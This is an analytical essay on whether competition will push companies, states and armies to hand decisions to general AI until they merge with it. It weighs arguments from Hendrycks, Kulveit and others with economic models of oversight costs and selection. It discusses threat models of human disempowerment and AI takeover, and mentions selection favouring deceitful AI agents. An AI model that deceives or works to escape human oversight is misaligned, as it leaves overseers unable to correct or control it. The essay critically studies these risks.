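# The claim that competition will merge companies, armies and political parties with general AI

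## What the claim says and where it comes from

The claim is that competition will force companies, states, armies and political parties to hand more and more decisions to general AI, until each organisation and its AI are one actor and the people inside it no longer decide anything important. General AI means AI that can do most of the thinking work people do, including planning and management. These organisations make decisions that no single member chose, and they compete with others of their kind. A company that falls behind its rivals loses profit, a state may lose territory, a party may lose votes, and any of them may cease to exist.

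The claim contains three claims of increasing strength. The weakest, the delegation claim, is that organisations will give machines authority over more of their decisions. A manager who drafts a letter with a chatbot has given it no authority, so this doesn't count as delegation. The pressure claim adds that organisations will delegate because those that refuse lose out to those that don't. The merger claim adds that partial delegation is unstable, so the process must end with AI in charge of the organisation's purposes as well as its administrative work.

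Evidence for the delegation claim, such as statistics on the spread of AI through offices, is not evidence for the merger claim. Suppose a bank lets software decide on loans. The bank has delegated those decisions, but it may have bought the software only because other banks had it, and might have lost no business by keeping its loan officers. The purchase is therefore weak evidence that competition forces banks to delegate, and even weaker evidence that software will one day decide what the bank is for.

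### Five levels of delegation

The bank also helps to separate degrees of delegation that the word "automation" runs together.

1. The machine informs. Software estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay, and a loan officer decides.
2. The machine recommends. The software proposes "refuse", and the officer accepts or rejects the proposal.
3. The machine acts after approval. The software prepares the contract and the payment, and releases both when the officer agrees.
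4. The machine acts and people review later. Applicants get an answer in seconds. Staff check a sample of the answers each month and can reverse them.
5. The machine sets the goals. The software decides how much risk the bank should run, which customers it should seek, and whether it should be lending to households at all.

One organisation can operate at several levels at once. A bank might leave credit-card limits to software at level 4 while its directors decide on a loan to a shipping line using only a level 1 forecast. The official level can also be lower than the real one. An officer with four hundred recommendations to clear in a day will probably approve most of them unread, which in practice puts the bank at level 4.

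The step from level 4 to level 5 differs from the earlier steps because the bank's people hand over the decision about what makes a loan good. Up to level 4 they still make that decision, however few loans they look at.

Merger is a further condition, in which AI makes an organisation's main decisions, including those about its goals, and people cannot in practice take them back. If a bank's directors let software set strategy but could drop it and return to last year's plan, the bank has reached level 5 without merging. A company with no human managers has not merged either if its owners can still hire some. The definition includes "in practice" because directors may keep a legal right to switch the software off when nobody left at the bank knows how to assess a loan, or when a week without the software would ruin the bank. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*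 (2026) defines delegated agency as artificial agency that human actors authorise and constrain for specific purposes. After a merger, the authorisation might well survive on paper, but people could no longer constrain the AI.

### Organisations as actors

All of this treats the bank as something that can have goals, an idea much older than computers. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by comparing living bodies with clockwork, then described the state as an "Artificiall Man", larger and stronger than the natural men who build it for their protection. As the political theorist David Runciman points out in *The Handover* (2023), Hobbes did not think the state was clever. Hobbes thought groups were usually stupider than the people in them, and wanted a mechanism that would keep working with a fool in charge. The state is powerful because it can act on a scale no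 individual can match. Hobbes called it an "artificial person", drawing on an old sense of "person" as a mask, something to which people attribute words and deeds whether or not it can think.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group agency* (2011) that group agents really exist, over and above the individuals who compose them. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List says that an agent must have states that represent how things are (its beliefs), states that represent how it would like things to be (its goals), and a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals in light of its beliefs. This definition doesn't require feelings. Not every collection of people qualifies as an agent. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street don't, and neither do workers on strike, because the agents are still the individual workers even though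 they act together.

Calling a company a non-human, self-interested actor is therefore a fairly modest claim. It means that a goal such as profit or survival explains what the company does, and that this goal belongs to the company and may not be any member's own. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of the self-interested rational agent better than any human does. Self-interest is an extra assumption, though. Churches and charities can also be group agents, and the definition doesn't require an organisation to value its own survival above everything else.

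Many people will object that only human beings have interests. They will say that nothing can feel good or bad to a company, and that "Microsoft wants higher profits" is shorthand for some managers and shareholders wanting them. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality, contrasts corporations with AI on this ground, since a corporation is an aggregation of humans and its decisions ultimately trace back to them. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) recalls older terms for the same doubt, in which collectives may have "aggregated" agency, a sum of what their members do, but never "conglomerated" agency that belongs to the collective itself.

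Part of the reply is an argument from explanation. Economists explain how firms behave, and scholars of international relations explain how states behave, by treating them as rational actors with aims. List argues that if our best theories need such actors, we have a provisional reason to believe that they exist, as we do with gravity. The argument is only as good as the theories, so it will not persuade somebody who thinks that the rational-actor model explains firms badly.

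A formal result that List and Pettit developed seems harder to avoid. Suppose a credit committee of three must approve a loan if the applicant's income, collateral and repayment record are all adequate. Ann doubts only the income, Ben only the collateral, and Carla only the record, so each of them alone would refuse the loan. But when the committee votes on the conditions one at a time, each passes by two votes to one, and the rule commits the committee to approving a loan that every member would refuse. More generally, the members' attitudes taken together may determine the group's attitudes, but if the group is to stay consistent, its view on a given question is not a function of the members' views on that question, by majority or otherwise. So "what the committee thinks" cannot always be shorthand for what its members think.

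None of this gives the bank a welfare of its own, and List and Pettit do not say that it does. They keep a privileged place for human beings, and List defends only limited rights for organisations, arguing that a company must be able to own property and make contracts to do its job. The philosopher Carol Rovane (2014) considers their position unstable because it combines individualism with the view that group agents are real. This dispute hardly matters for the merger claim, because an organisation can succeed or fail against its rivals because of what it does, whether or not it can suffer.

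A more important difference between organisations and machines is that a group agent cannot act unless some of its members act, as List notes, whereas an AI system, once running, may need little or no human input. He nevertheless regards group agents as a special case of AI in which the hardware is social instead of electronic, and expects technology to blur the boundary. If it does, staff will lose some of their present ability to stop a company by refusing orders or going home, because each decision that moves into software removes a chance for someone to refuse.

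### From Wiener to *The Handover*

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had this worry by 1950. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he wrote that when an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little that its raw material is alive. He called bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood". He saw the same danger in entrusting decisions to them as to machines of metal, because people who ask the wrong questions won't get the right answers from either. Wiener did not predict that organisations would merge with machines, and he thought there was still time to choose, though not much.

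Later computer scientists took the comparison literally. Benjamin Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, observed that a corporation solves problems and chooses means to its goals, and so meets a leading textbook's definition of an intelligent agent. He considered the risk of a takeover by intelligent robots very small, and described people and corporations as two kinds of intelligent being with closely linked interests.

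In *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), the computer scientist and inventor W. Daniel Hillis argued that governments and corporations had drifted from their designers' intentions and developed goals of their own, and that thinking machines would be "like that, only more so". He treated this as a hard but not hopeless design problem. In a later essay on Wiener, he called states and corporations "hybrid superintelligences", networks of people and information technology that know and command more than any individual can.

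In *Emergences*, a talk to fellow scientists, Hillis (2019) put AI inside these hybrids. He argued that AI is becoming the brain of organisations that already have their own aims, because corporations pay for most large-scale AI and states are catching up. He therefore advised against picturing a runaway AI acting alone. He also described the effect on low-level employees, who could once quietly ignore a senseless or unkind company policy. When the policy is written into software, they often cannot help the customer even if they want to.

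Hillis bases his view that nobody controls such organisations on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle of cybernetics. As he states it, a controller needs as many states as the thing it controls. No chief executive has as many states as Google. The argument proves less than he thinks, because the variety a controller needs depends on how narrowly it wants to control the result. A regulator who only wants to close a bank does not have to match the bank's complexity.

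Hillis's remarks on inevitability are mixed. He says that corporations already have more political power than individuals and that this cannot be reversed, but also that people are not powerless to influence these organisations' goals. He is hopeful about the larger transition, which he compares to single cells giving up independent reproduction to join a body and generally being better off for it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who was at the talk, asked what was new, since Josiah Wedgwood's factories were imposing uniform procedures in the 1780s and the industrial age on the whole left people healthier. Hillis answered that the East India Company could not check whether everyone followed a policy and Google can, but he then allowed that his "now" included the railway and the telegraph. If the transition is that old, its history shows organisations absorbing one information technology after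 another, which is little evidence about whether the next one will take decisions about goals away from people. Another participant, Tom Griffiths, gave a better answer. He said that doing the same thing far more efficiently can be a real change, because a badly chosen objective does limited harm until something pursues it well.

The slogan that corporations are "slow AI" comes from the science-fiction writer Charles Stross. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in December 2017, he dated the invention of artificial intelligence to some point between 1553 and 1844, the year a British law let anyone register a company for a fee. Asked whether he meant it literally, he said "almost literally". On this view, a company is a group of people who turn inputs into outputs by following rules, and it makes little difference whether a person or a program applies those rules.

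Stross also came close to the pressure claim. He argued that every company has to bring in revenue, which he compared to breathing, and that a company that fails to do so goes bust or is absorbed by a bigger one. It therefore keeps each employee only while that employee does the job more efficiently than software. This argument is about individual jobs. Even if software replaced every employee, the argument would leave open who sets the company's goals. Stross rejected the "singularity", the idea that self-improving AI will suddenly transform the world, and in 2017 he saw little sign of human-like, self-directed AI. He expected tools that people could not understand, in the hands of companies that regulators were too slow to restrain, though he called a bleak future "not inevitable".

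Runciman had been comparing states and corporations with AI since at least *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017), a talk at a machine-learning conference. *The Handover* adds a history, in which modern states and corporations spread from the seventeenth century onwards because people could copy them from place to place, almost like machines. They changed human life so much that he calls their rise "the First Singularity". A second, driven by AI, would take place in a world that states and corporations still dominate. He expects them to fight over who controls AI, but he fears that they will stop fighting and begin to cooperate with each other and with AI systems, leaving people out. States and corporations have so far never become fully independent of the people who make them up, and he asks whether thinking machines may change that. He insists that people still have to choose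 what kind of artificial agents they can live with.

The physicist Garrett Lisi asserted the merger claim outright in *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, a short 2015 essay for the online magazine Edge. He reasoned that human boards nominally run corporations but are used to delegating power, and will delegate more of it to computers as computers get better at running companies. He predicted that "the corporate boards of the future will be circuit boards," and that machines would take over more and more decisions, including strategy, until they ran the world. Lisi expected this to go well in business, at least for a while, because machine-run companies would have to make money under existing law. He was much more afraid of a government with a superintelligent brain, since governments write their own laws. This contrast seems too neat, given that Hillis and Stross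 both complain that companies already bend the rules they compete under. A larger gap in the argument is that a habit of delegating explains why a board would give power away, but not why a board that regretted it couldn't take the power back. Dan Hendrycks, and later Jan Kulveit and colleagues, looked for that explanation in competition.

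## Why rivalry could force organisations to delegate

In Garrett Lisi's account, corporate boards give power to computers out of habit, which they could reconsider. The competition argument gives a reason why they might not dare to. It has five premises.

1. AI makes some of an organisation's decisions better, faster or more cheaply than people do.
2. Human review of those decisions uses up part of the advantage.
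3. Some rivals will therefore drop the review.
4. Organisations that keep it lose profit, territory or votes, and in time they shrink or disappear.
5. No organisation can stop this by abstaining, and the rivals will not all agree to abstain.

If all five hold, organisations will delegate even when nobody inside them wants to. That would establish the pressure claim but not the merger claim. As the AI researcher Tom Davidson has objected, a firm could automate every routine decision while its owners continued to set its goals and direct it.

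Rivalry matters to the argument because superior software alone doesn't obviously take control away from anyone. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a 2024 wiki page, argues without mentioning rivals that people will lose control because AI will decide better, more cheaply or faster, so most decisions will go to AI wherever competence matters. The page's main counterargument is that people already own software far superior to them, which makes many "decisions" for them, and they do not seem any less powerful for it. A defender of the competition argument can reply that these owners stay in charge by checking and overruling the software, and that competition will make the checking too expensive.

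Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, illustrates this with a story he labels hypothetical and speculative. Companies first use AI for emails, advertising and administration, and their staff check its output carefully. After months or years without a correction, the companies remove the checks to save money. One firm's AI writes successful advertisements from detailed instructions for a year, and the firm then finds it more efficient to ask for a whole new campaign based on what worked before. The firm may also let the AI spend money, direct other AIs, and hire or fire staff so that it can carry out such vague tasks. Hendrycks writes that companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted".

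In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI seeks power. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, and possibly to become uncompetitive. They expect the same of states that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation.

Hendrycks is mainly concerned with competition among AIs, in which firms keep and copy the agents that serve them best and so spread whatever traits helped those agents succeed, including deceit. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with competition among organisations. The merger claim depends on this second kind of competition, because AIs could evolve quickly inside a handful of companies while the same companies remained dominant.

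### Whether human review costs performance

Hendrycks defends the first premise largely by comparing hardware. Microprocessors run at least a million times faster than neurons, so a machine could have the equivalent of eleven days to think for every second a person has. This is weak evidence about organisations, because we can't infer from a chip's speed how long a decision takes, and a company that wants to open a factory will also wait for permits, suppliers and construction.

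His point about copying is better, and Kulveit and colleagues make it too. It takes years to train a second good loan officer, but only more computing to run a second copy of good software. They add that employers must pay people minimum wages, make social contributions and cover the cost of safety rules, while using AI brings few comparable charges. That part of AI's advantage comes from the law, not from better decisions, so a legislature could remove it with a tax.

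Management is the work that matters most to the merger claim, but there is little evidence on how well AI does it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that field studies found no measurable difference in performance when AI took over managerial roles, and that workers disliked AI managers. AI has improved a great deal since those studies, so the finding on performance may be out of date.

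On the second premise, Hendrycks considers whether AIs will want people around for variety, since a varied group often judges better than a single expert. He replies that people would stop adding this benefit once AIs are better at everything, just as adding toddlers to a jury of adults doesn't improve it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI will work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee it closely.

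*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested something close to the jury argument by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The results are given as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, which puts studies of accuracy, error and quality on the same scale. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.23).

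The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

One study in the collection shows both outcomes. It used the same design, with equally accurate AI, on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it.

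The results support the competition argument, at least for the hotel reviews. A company whose staff work without AI does better by giving them AI, and better still by letting the AI work alone, so it could hand over control without ever planning to.

However, more than 95% of the systems used level 2 delegation, in which a person makes the final choice after seeing the AI's suggestion. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about level 4, in which software acts and staff inspect a sample afterwards. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In the smaller group of creative tasks, combining people and AI had a slight advantage (g = 0.19), which could be due to chance. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the work in advance.

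Most of the software was also of an older kind. Two years later the same researchers built a set of AI agents that finds, reads and codes new experiments on generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, a finding the researchers call exploratory. They checked only small samples of their agents' work. Still, finding the same pattern in a nearly separate set of studies makes it much harder to attribute the pattern to old software.

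*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) suggests how a more capable AI can make a human-AI pair less accurate. A perfectly rational person who combines their own evidence with an AI's can't do worse than either alone. But real people may count evidence twice because they don't notice that the AI is using it too, or they may trust the AI too much or too little. In the paper's experiment, GPT-4o did better by itself than with a human partner, while the weaker Llama-3.1-8b was on the borderline between helping the pair and outperforming it.

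If that is right, the loss comes from how people use advice, and an organisation can reduce it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly concludes from the earlier meta-analysis that where AI is already stronger and the answers can be scored, human input has repeatedly made results worse unless someone carefully designed the collaboration.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of careful design. The researchers had AI agents carry out social science research from start to finish, in 280 runs on four datasets. Left unconstrained, the agents made critical errors in 72% of runs, a rate high enough to make review easy to justify. The rate fell to 16% when the researchers confined the language models to reasoning, gave the data handling and statistics to fixed code, and required human approval at three points. This comparison changes several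 things at once, but a further 80 runs suggest that the fixed code and the human approvals each helped.

The experiments also leave out the main reason many organisations review decisions, which is to catch rare and expensive errors. They measure average accuracy over a modest number of cases. A bank may keep a loan officer to catch the one application in a thousand that would cause a huge loss, and the officer could be worth paying even if the reviews slightly lower average accuracy. The second premise therefore has good support for routine choices that AI makes better than people do, but much less where the concern is rare and expensive errors.

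### Who pays for the errors

Suppose checking an automated decision costs $2, and one decision in 1,000 contains an error that would cost $5,000 unless a check caught it. Each check then prevents an average loss of $5. A firm that bears the whole loss gains $3 per decision by checking, so it should keep its reviewers whatever its rivals do.

If the firm bears a fifth of the loss, perhaps because customers can prove the fault only one time in five, a check still costs $2 but saves the firm only $1, so the firm stops checking. Over a million decisions, the firm gains $1 million and everyone else loses $4 million. With these figures, a check covers its cost only if the firm bears at least 40% of the loss.

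A firm might also stop checking because the AI has improved. If the costly error occurs once in 10,000 decisions, each check prevents an average loss of 50 cents, so even a fully liable firm should stop paying $2 per check. An outsider who sees a company dismiss its reviewers can't tell from that alone whether the software has become reliable or the company has found someone else to bear the cost of errors.

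A company may not know how often its AI makes mistakes. Hendrycks expects firms to remove oversight after a long run without corrections, but a clean record is poor evidence that there are no rare errors. If the AI gets one in 1,000 decisions wrong on average, a firm that checks 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance of finding no errors.

Hendrycks's historical evidence for the third premise comes from AI research. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later developers switched to programs that teach themselves, which performed better but were harder to understand. He blames this on competition to build the most impressive models. But not understanding a chess program hurts nobody, so we can't infer from this example what a bank or an army would do when mistakes cause serious harm. He also expects less responsible companies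 to replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". That prediction is more useful here, because a firm that expects to escape detection bears only part of the consequences of its errors.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) bases a general theory on comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. More computing keeps lowering the cost of automation, but the cost of verification depends on people. In the model, it equals the reviewer's wage multiplied by the time a mistake takes to become apparent, divided by the available stock of human experience. A picture costs little to verify because a glance is enough, whereas a corporate strategy may take years to fail, and someone has to be responsible for it in the meantime.

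Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check fall into what they call the runaway risk zone. They call unverified deployment "privately rational" because a company will use AI for these tasks without checks whenever its own expected loss from failure is smaller than the cost of checking. In the formal version, each company bears some fraction, between zero and one, of the harm that its unverified work causes. A planner who cared about everyone's losses would act as if the fraction were one. Any lower fraction leads to too little checking, and companies that bear none of the harm stop checking altogether. In the example of the $2 check, the fraction is a fifth.

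Competition further discourages checking in two ways. Checking produces precedents, tools and safety knowledge that other firms can use for free, so each firm has a reason to leave the checking to its rivals. And if buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, they won't pay extra for checking, so a firm that checks has higher costs but can't charge more.

Catalini and colleagues also expect review to become more expensive over time. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it, so a firm that automates those parts stops producing future reviewers. The remaining reviewers correct the AI's mistakes, and their corrections become training material for their replacement. Kulveit and colleagues foresee that people and firms will also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. If the cost of the $2 check rose to $4, a firm would have to bear 80% of the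 loss for the check to be worth keeping, and above $5 no amount of liability would justify it. Using AI to check AI might cost less, but a checker with the same training as the system it checks will probably have the same blind spots.

One of their historical examples, the 2021 collapse of Zillow Offers, fits the theory badly. Zillow Offers was a house-buying business whose pricing model kept overvaluing homes. Zillow misjudged a risk that it bore itself, and its losses ought to make its rivals more careful.

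They think the bad outcome is avoidable, but that trying to slow automation is futile. Their remedies aim to make deployers pay for the harm they cause. Governments would impose strict liability (liability without proof of negligence) and require companies that run highly autonomous AI to buy insurance or hold capital in proportion to the possible damage. Standard incident reports and records of what each system did would let insurers price the risk. Public money would pay for shared databases of failures and for simulators where people could gain the judgement they no longer learn on the job. A coalition of democracies would keep uncertified AI services out of its markets.

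This would work in the $2 example, because any rule that raised the firm's share of the loss above 40% would lead it to bring the reviewers back. It would be harder with errors that surface years later, which cost the most to check in Catalini and colleagues' theory and are also the hardest to attribute to a particular firm. The researchers concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the wider damage from systems close to general AI.

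### How quickly careful organisations would lose ground

Hendrycks says natural selection requires three conditions, formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The conditions are not specific to living things. Applied to companies, they would require that some firms delegate by dropping their reviewers and others don't, that each firm keeps to its practice, and that the firms that delegate grow faster.

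How quickly delegating firms gain market share can be calculated from the odds, which are their share divided by everyone else's. If delegators grow 10% faster than the others each year, the odds rise by a factor of 1.1 each year, however fast the market itself grows. Delegators who start with 1% of the market have odds of 1 to 99, and they hold half the market when the odds reach 1 to 1. With a yearly growth advantage of s, that takes ln 99 / ln(1 + s) years.

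| Yearly growth advantage | Years from 1% to half the market | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 232 | 464 |
| 10% | 48 | 96 |
| 50% | 11 | 23 |

A 2% annual growth advantage hardly matters, because it would take 232 years to transform an industry, and few companies or technologies last that long. A 10% advantage would have to persist for half a century. In the first year it would raise the delegating firms' share only from 1% to about 1.1%, which their rivals might never notice. For selection to transform an industry within a decade or so, delegating firms would have to outgrow the rest by roughly 50% a year.

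The calculation leaves out copying. Hendrycks supports his account with the Price equation, a formula for how the average of a trait changes in a population. The full equation has one term for members that grow at different rates and another for members that themselves change. The table covers only the first. Hendrycks's example of evolution outside biology involves both. Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft then survived by building a new browser, Edge, on the same technology as Chrome.

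Copying can spread a practice through an industry in a few years. But firms also copy practices that don't help them, so the spread of a practice is weaker evidence that competition forced firms to adopt it. The growth model is also open to question, because economists doubt that more efficient firms reliably grow at the expense of less efficient ones. It suits armies badly too, because a war can bring about within weeks a change that takes decades in the table.

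### Why both sides might delegate and both lose

Rivalry can push owners to delegate even to someone who decides no better than they do, as the economists John Vickers, in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), showed. They wrote about human managers, but the reasoning also applies to a program.

Two firms sell the same product and choose quantities q₁ and q₂. The price falls by one unit for each extra unit sold. If the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the cost of making a unit is 1, the margin on each unit is 1 − q₁ − q₂, and Firm 1's profit is q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂).

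If both owners set quantities themselves, firm 1 earns the most by choosing q₁ = (1 − q₂)/2, and firm 2 by choosing q₂ = (1 − q₁)/2. Both equations hold only when each firm sells 1/3. The margin is then 1/3, so each firm earns 1/9.

Now the owner of firm 1 hands the decision to a program, with instructions to maximise profit plus a bonus b for every unit sold. The bonus exists only in those instructions, so the owner never pays it. The program chooses q₁ = (1 + b − q₂)/2, which is more than a profit-maximiser would sell. Firm 2 sees this and cuts its output to avoid driving the price down further. Solving the two equations gives q₁ = (1 + 2b)/3 and q₂ = (1 − b)/3, with a margin of (1 − b)/3. Firm 1's actual profit is (1 + 2b)(1 − b)/9, which is highest when b = 1/4. Firm 1 then sells 1/2 and firm 2 sells 1/4, at a margin of 1/4, so firm 1 earns 1/8 and firm 2 earns 1/16.

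If both owners delegate, each chooses the best bonus given the other's. For firm 1 this means 1 − 4b₁ − b₂ = 0, and by symmetry both bonuses are 1/5. Each firm sells 2/5 at a margin of 1/5 and earns 2/25.

| Profits (firm 1, firm 2) | Firm 2's owner decides | Firm 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's owner decides | 1/9, 1/9 | 1/16, 1/8 |
| Firm 1 delegates | 1/8, 1/16 | 2/25, 2/25 |

Firm 1 earns more by delegating whether firm 2 delegates (2/25 instead of 1/16) or not (1/8 instead of 1/9). The same is true for firm 2, so both delegate, and each earns 28% less than if neither had. Customers benefit because total output rises from 2/3 to 4/5 and the price falls.

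The program in this model is no smarter than firm 1's owner, and it helps firm 1 only because firm 2 believes the program will keep selling aggressively whatever happens. If the owner could secretly change the program's instructions, firm 2 would have no reason to back off. Rivalry therefore gives owners a motive to make delegation visible and hard to undo, a motive missing from Lisi's account of boards.

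The model doesn't describe a merger, because the owners still choose the bonus and so still set the goal. Its results also depend on how firms compete. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms set prices instead of quantities, owners prefer a delegate who keeps prices high. Delegation can then raise both firms' profits at their customers' expense, so it would be odd to say that rivalry forced the owners to delegate.

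Catalini and colleagues apply the same kind of dilemma to states. In their model, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient, and work on safety slows capability down. Each country therefore cuts safety to the minimum. This result is almost built into the formula, which has no term for harm from a country's own unsafe AI, so a country with no rival would make the same cut. They justify this by arguing that defeat by an opponent is an immediate danger, while loss of control over AI is a future one. A government that feared both would face a harder choice than the one in the model.

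Writers who share the worry disagree most about whether rivals could agree to stop. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether states could regulate companies, and argue that companies will use their growing wealth to influence the state, as the tobacco industry did for decades. They add that a state which supports its citizens by taxing AI profits no longer depends on the citizens' own taxes, and so has less reason to listen to them. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. Tobacco is a mixed precedent, though, since many governments eventually restricted it against the wishes of a rich industry.

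Hendrycks allows that coordination could prevent the competitive struggle and thwart natural selection, but says it would have to be unprecedented. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, is more hopeful. He describes a similar race, in which companies want a share of the world economy's annual output of roughly $100 trillion and nations fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage. But because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, he thinks governments could enforce caps on computing power through them. He would combine the caps with strict liability for the most dangerous systems.

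### When the argument fails on its own terms

The argument can fail even if AI is as capable as its proponents expect, most simply because the advantage from delegating may be small. If delegation makes a firm grow 2% faster, a careful rival has generations to watch and copy whatever proves safe. It may not need to copy at all if a few customers prefer to deal with a person. Advantages also tend to shrink as they spread. Once every bank has bought the same software, no bank grows faster than the others because of it, although by then they may find it hard to go back.

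Full liability reverses the effect of competition. When firms in the $2 example bear the whole loss, checking costs $2 per decision and not checking costs $5 on average, so in the selection model, competition favours human review. This works only if firms can pay for the damage they cause. Even under full liability, a company worth $1 million whose AI could do $1 billion of damage would bear at most a thousandth of that loss, unless the law also required it to insure. An army that harms people abroad may not face any court.

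If a rule binds every rival, none has to fear being the only one to hold back. In the game with two sellers, both owners would welcome a ban on delegation, since each would earn 1/9 instead of 2/25. But the ban would raise prices, so customers would have good reason to object, and a competition authority might see it as an agreement not to compete. A duty to review high-risk decisions is easier to defend, because it prevents harm to outsiders and adds the same $2 to every firm's costs. Since a national rule binds only the firms within its reach, Catalini and colleagues want to make meeting their standards a condition of market access. A foreign company that wants the customers would then have to accept the checks too.

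Monopoly removes this pressure. A single seller in the same market would choose to sell 1/2 and would earn 1/4, and any bonus for extra sales would only reduce its profit, since it has no rival to intimidate. Hendrycks's optimistic story, which he considers highly improbable, depends on one trustworthy laboratory gaining a monopoly by discovering how to build human-level AI and selling it so cheaply that nobody bothers to compete. A monopolist might still delegate to save money, but it could reverse that decision without losing ground to a rival. The public would then depend on the good judgement of one organisation, with no competitor to turn to if that judgement failed.

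## Whether organisations behave as the argument assumes

According to the competition argument, an organisation that falls behind must copy its rivals or shrink. Yet some badly run firms survive for decades, and states hardly ever disappear. Economists, sociologists and scholars of international relations have disputed since the 1950s how well this account describes real institutions. The fourth premise, that organisations which keep human review will lose ground, depends on the answer.

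### Selection without foresight

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) showed how competition could shape an industry even if nobody in it knew what they were doing. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers who happened to pick that road are still moving, though an observer might think they chose it wisely. In the same way, firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended.

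If Alchian is right, asking managers why they use AI won't settle whether competition made them do it. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells a researcher that he hasn't changed his workforce. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive, so the industry ends up using less labour even though no firm changed its workforce. An industry could likewise move towards automated decisions while every manager truthfully denied having automated anything in response to a rival.

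Alchian also argued that a firm has to beat only its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. If every bank keeps its loan officers, keeping them puts no bank at a disadvantage. Banks come under pressure to drop them only when one bank does so and performs better.

Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that firms behave as if they maximised their expected returns, much as an expert billiard player shoots as if he had worked out the geometry. Firms whose habits happen to fit this pattern gain resources and expand, while the rest lose resources and survive only if someone supplies more from outside. *Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of evolutionary theories of strategy, calls Alchian's version "much milder" because it predicts firms that are better than their rivals, not necessarily the best possible. The milder version is enough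 for the competition argument. But Friedman's remark about outside resources points to a large exception, since a state-owned bank, a party with a rich donor or a start-up living on its investors' money can make losses for years without changing how it operates.

Kenneth Waltz applied similar reasoning to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No authority stands above states to protect them, so each must look after itself, and those that do it badly suffer. States therefore copy whoever is winning. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other continental powers imitated its general staff, a permanent body of trained officers who planned wars in advance. This is an apt precedent for AI because they copied a way of making decisions, not a weapon.

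Britain and the United States did not copy the Prussian staff system at the time. Waltz explained this by saying they were outside the immediate arena of competition. He may well have been right, but if we can identify the arena only by seeing who copied, no state's failure to copy could count against his theory. Testing the theory requires measuring competition separately from copying.

Waltz also observed that few states die, while many firms do. Competition therefore has to change states mainly through imitation, rather than by eliminating the weak ones as bankruptcy does among firms, and a government can imitate the wrong thing.

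Some evidence for the pattern Waltz described comes from much earlier history. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) recorded which of 46 military technologies were present in 373 societies, across 35 regions and almost 10,000 years. They argue that once a technology had proved itself in war, neighbouring societies had to adopt it or risk their existence, as when mounted warfare spread outwards from the Eurasian steppe. World population, a region's closeness to the Silk Routes, and the earlier arrival of iron-working and horse-riding strongly predicted the region's military technology. A society's own population, territory and sophistication of government played no major role.

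This fits "adapt or die" in that a society's surroundings mattered more than its internal character. But the Silk Routes carried ideas as well as threats, so the effect of being close to them could come from fear of neighbours or from learning from them. The data also sample societies only once a century, so a society could have resisted a new weapon for two or three generations without it showing.

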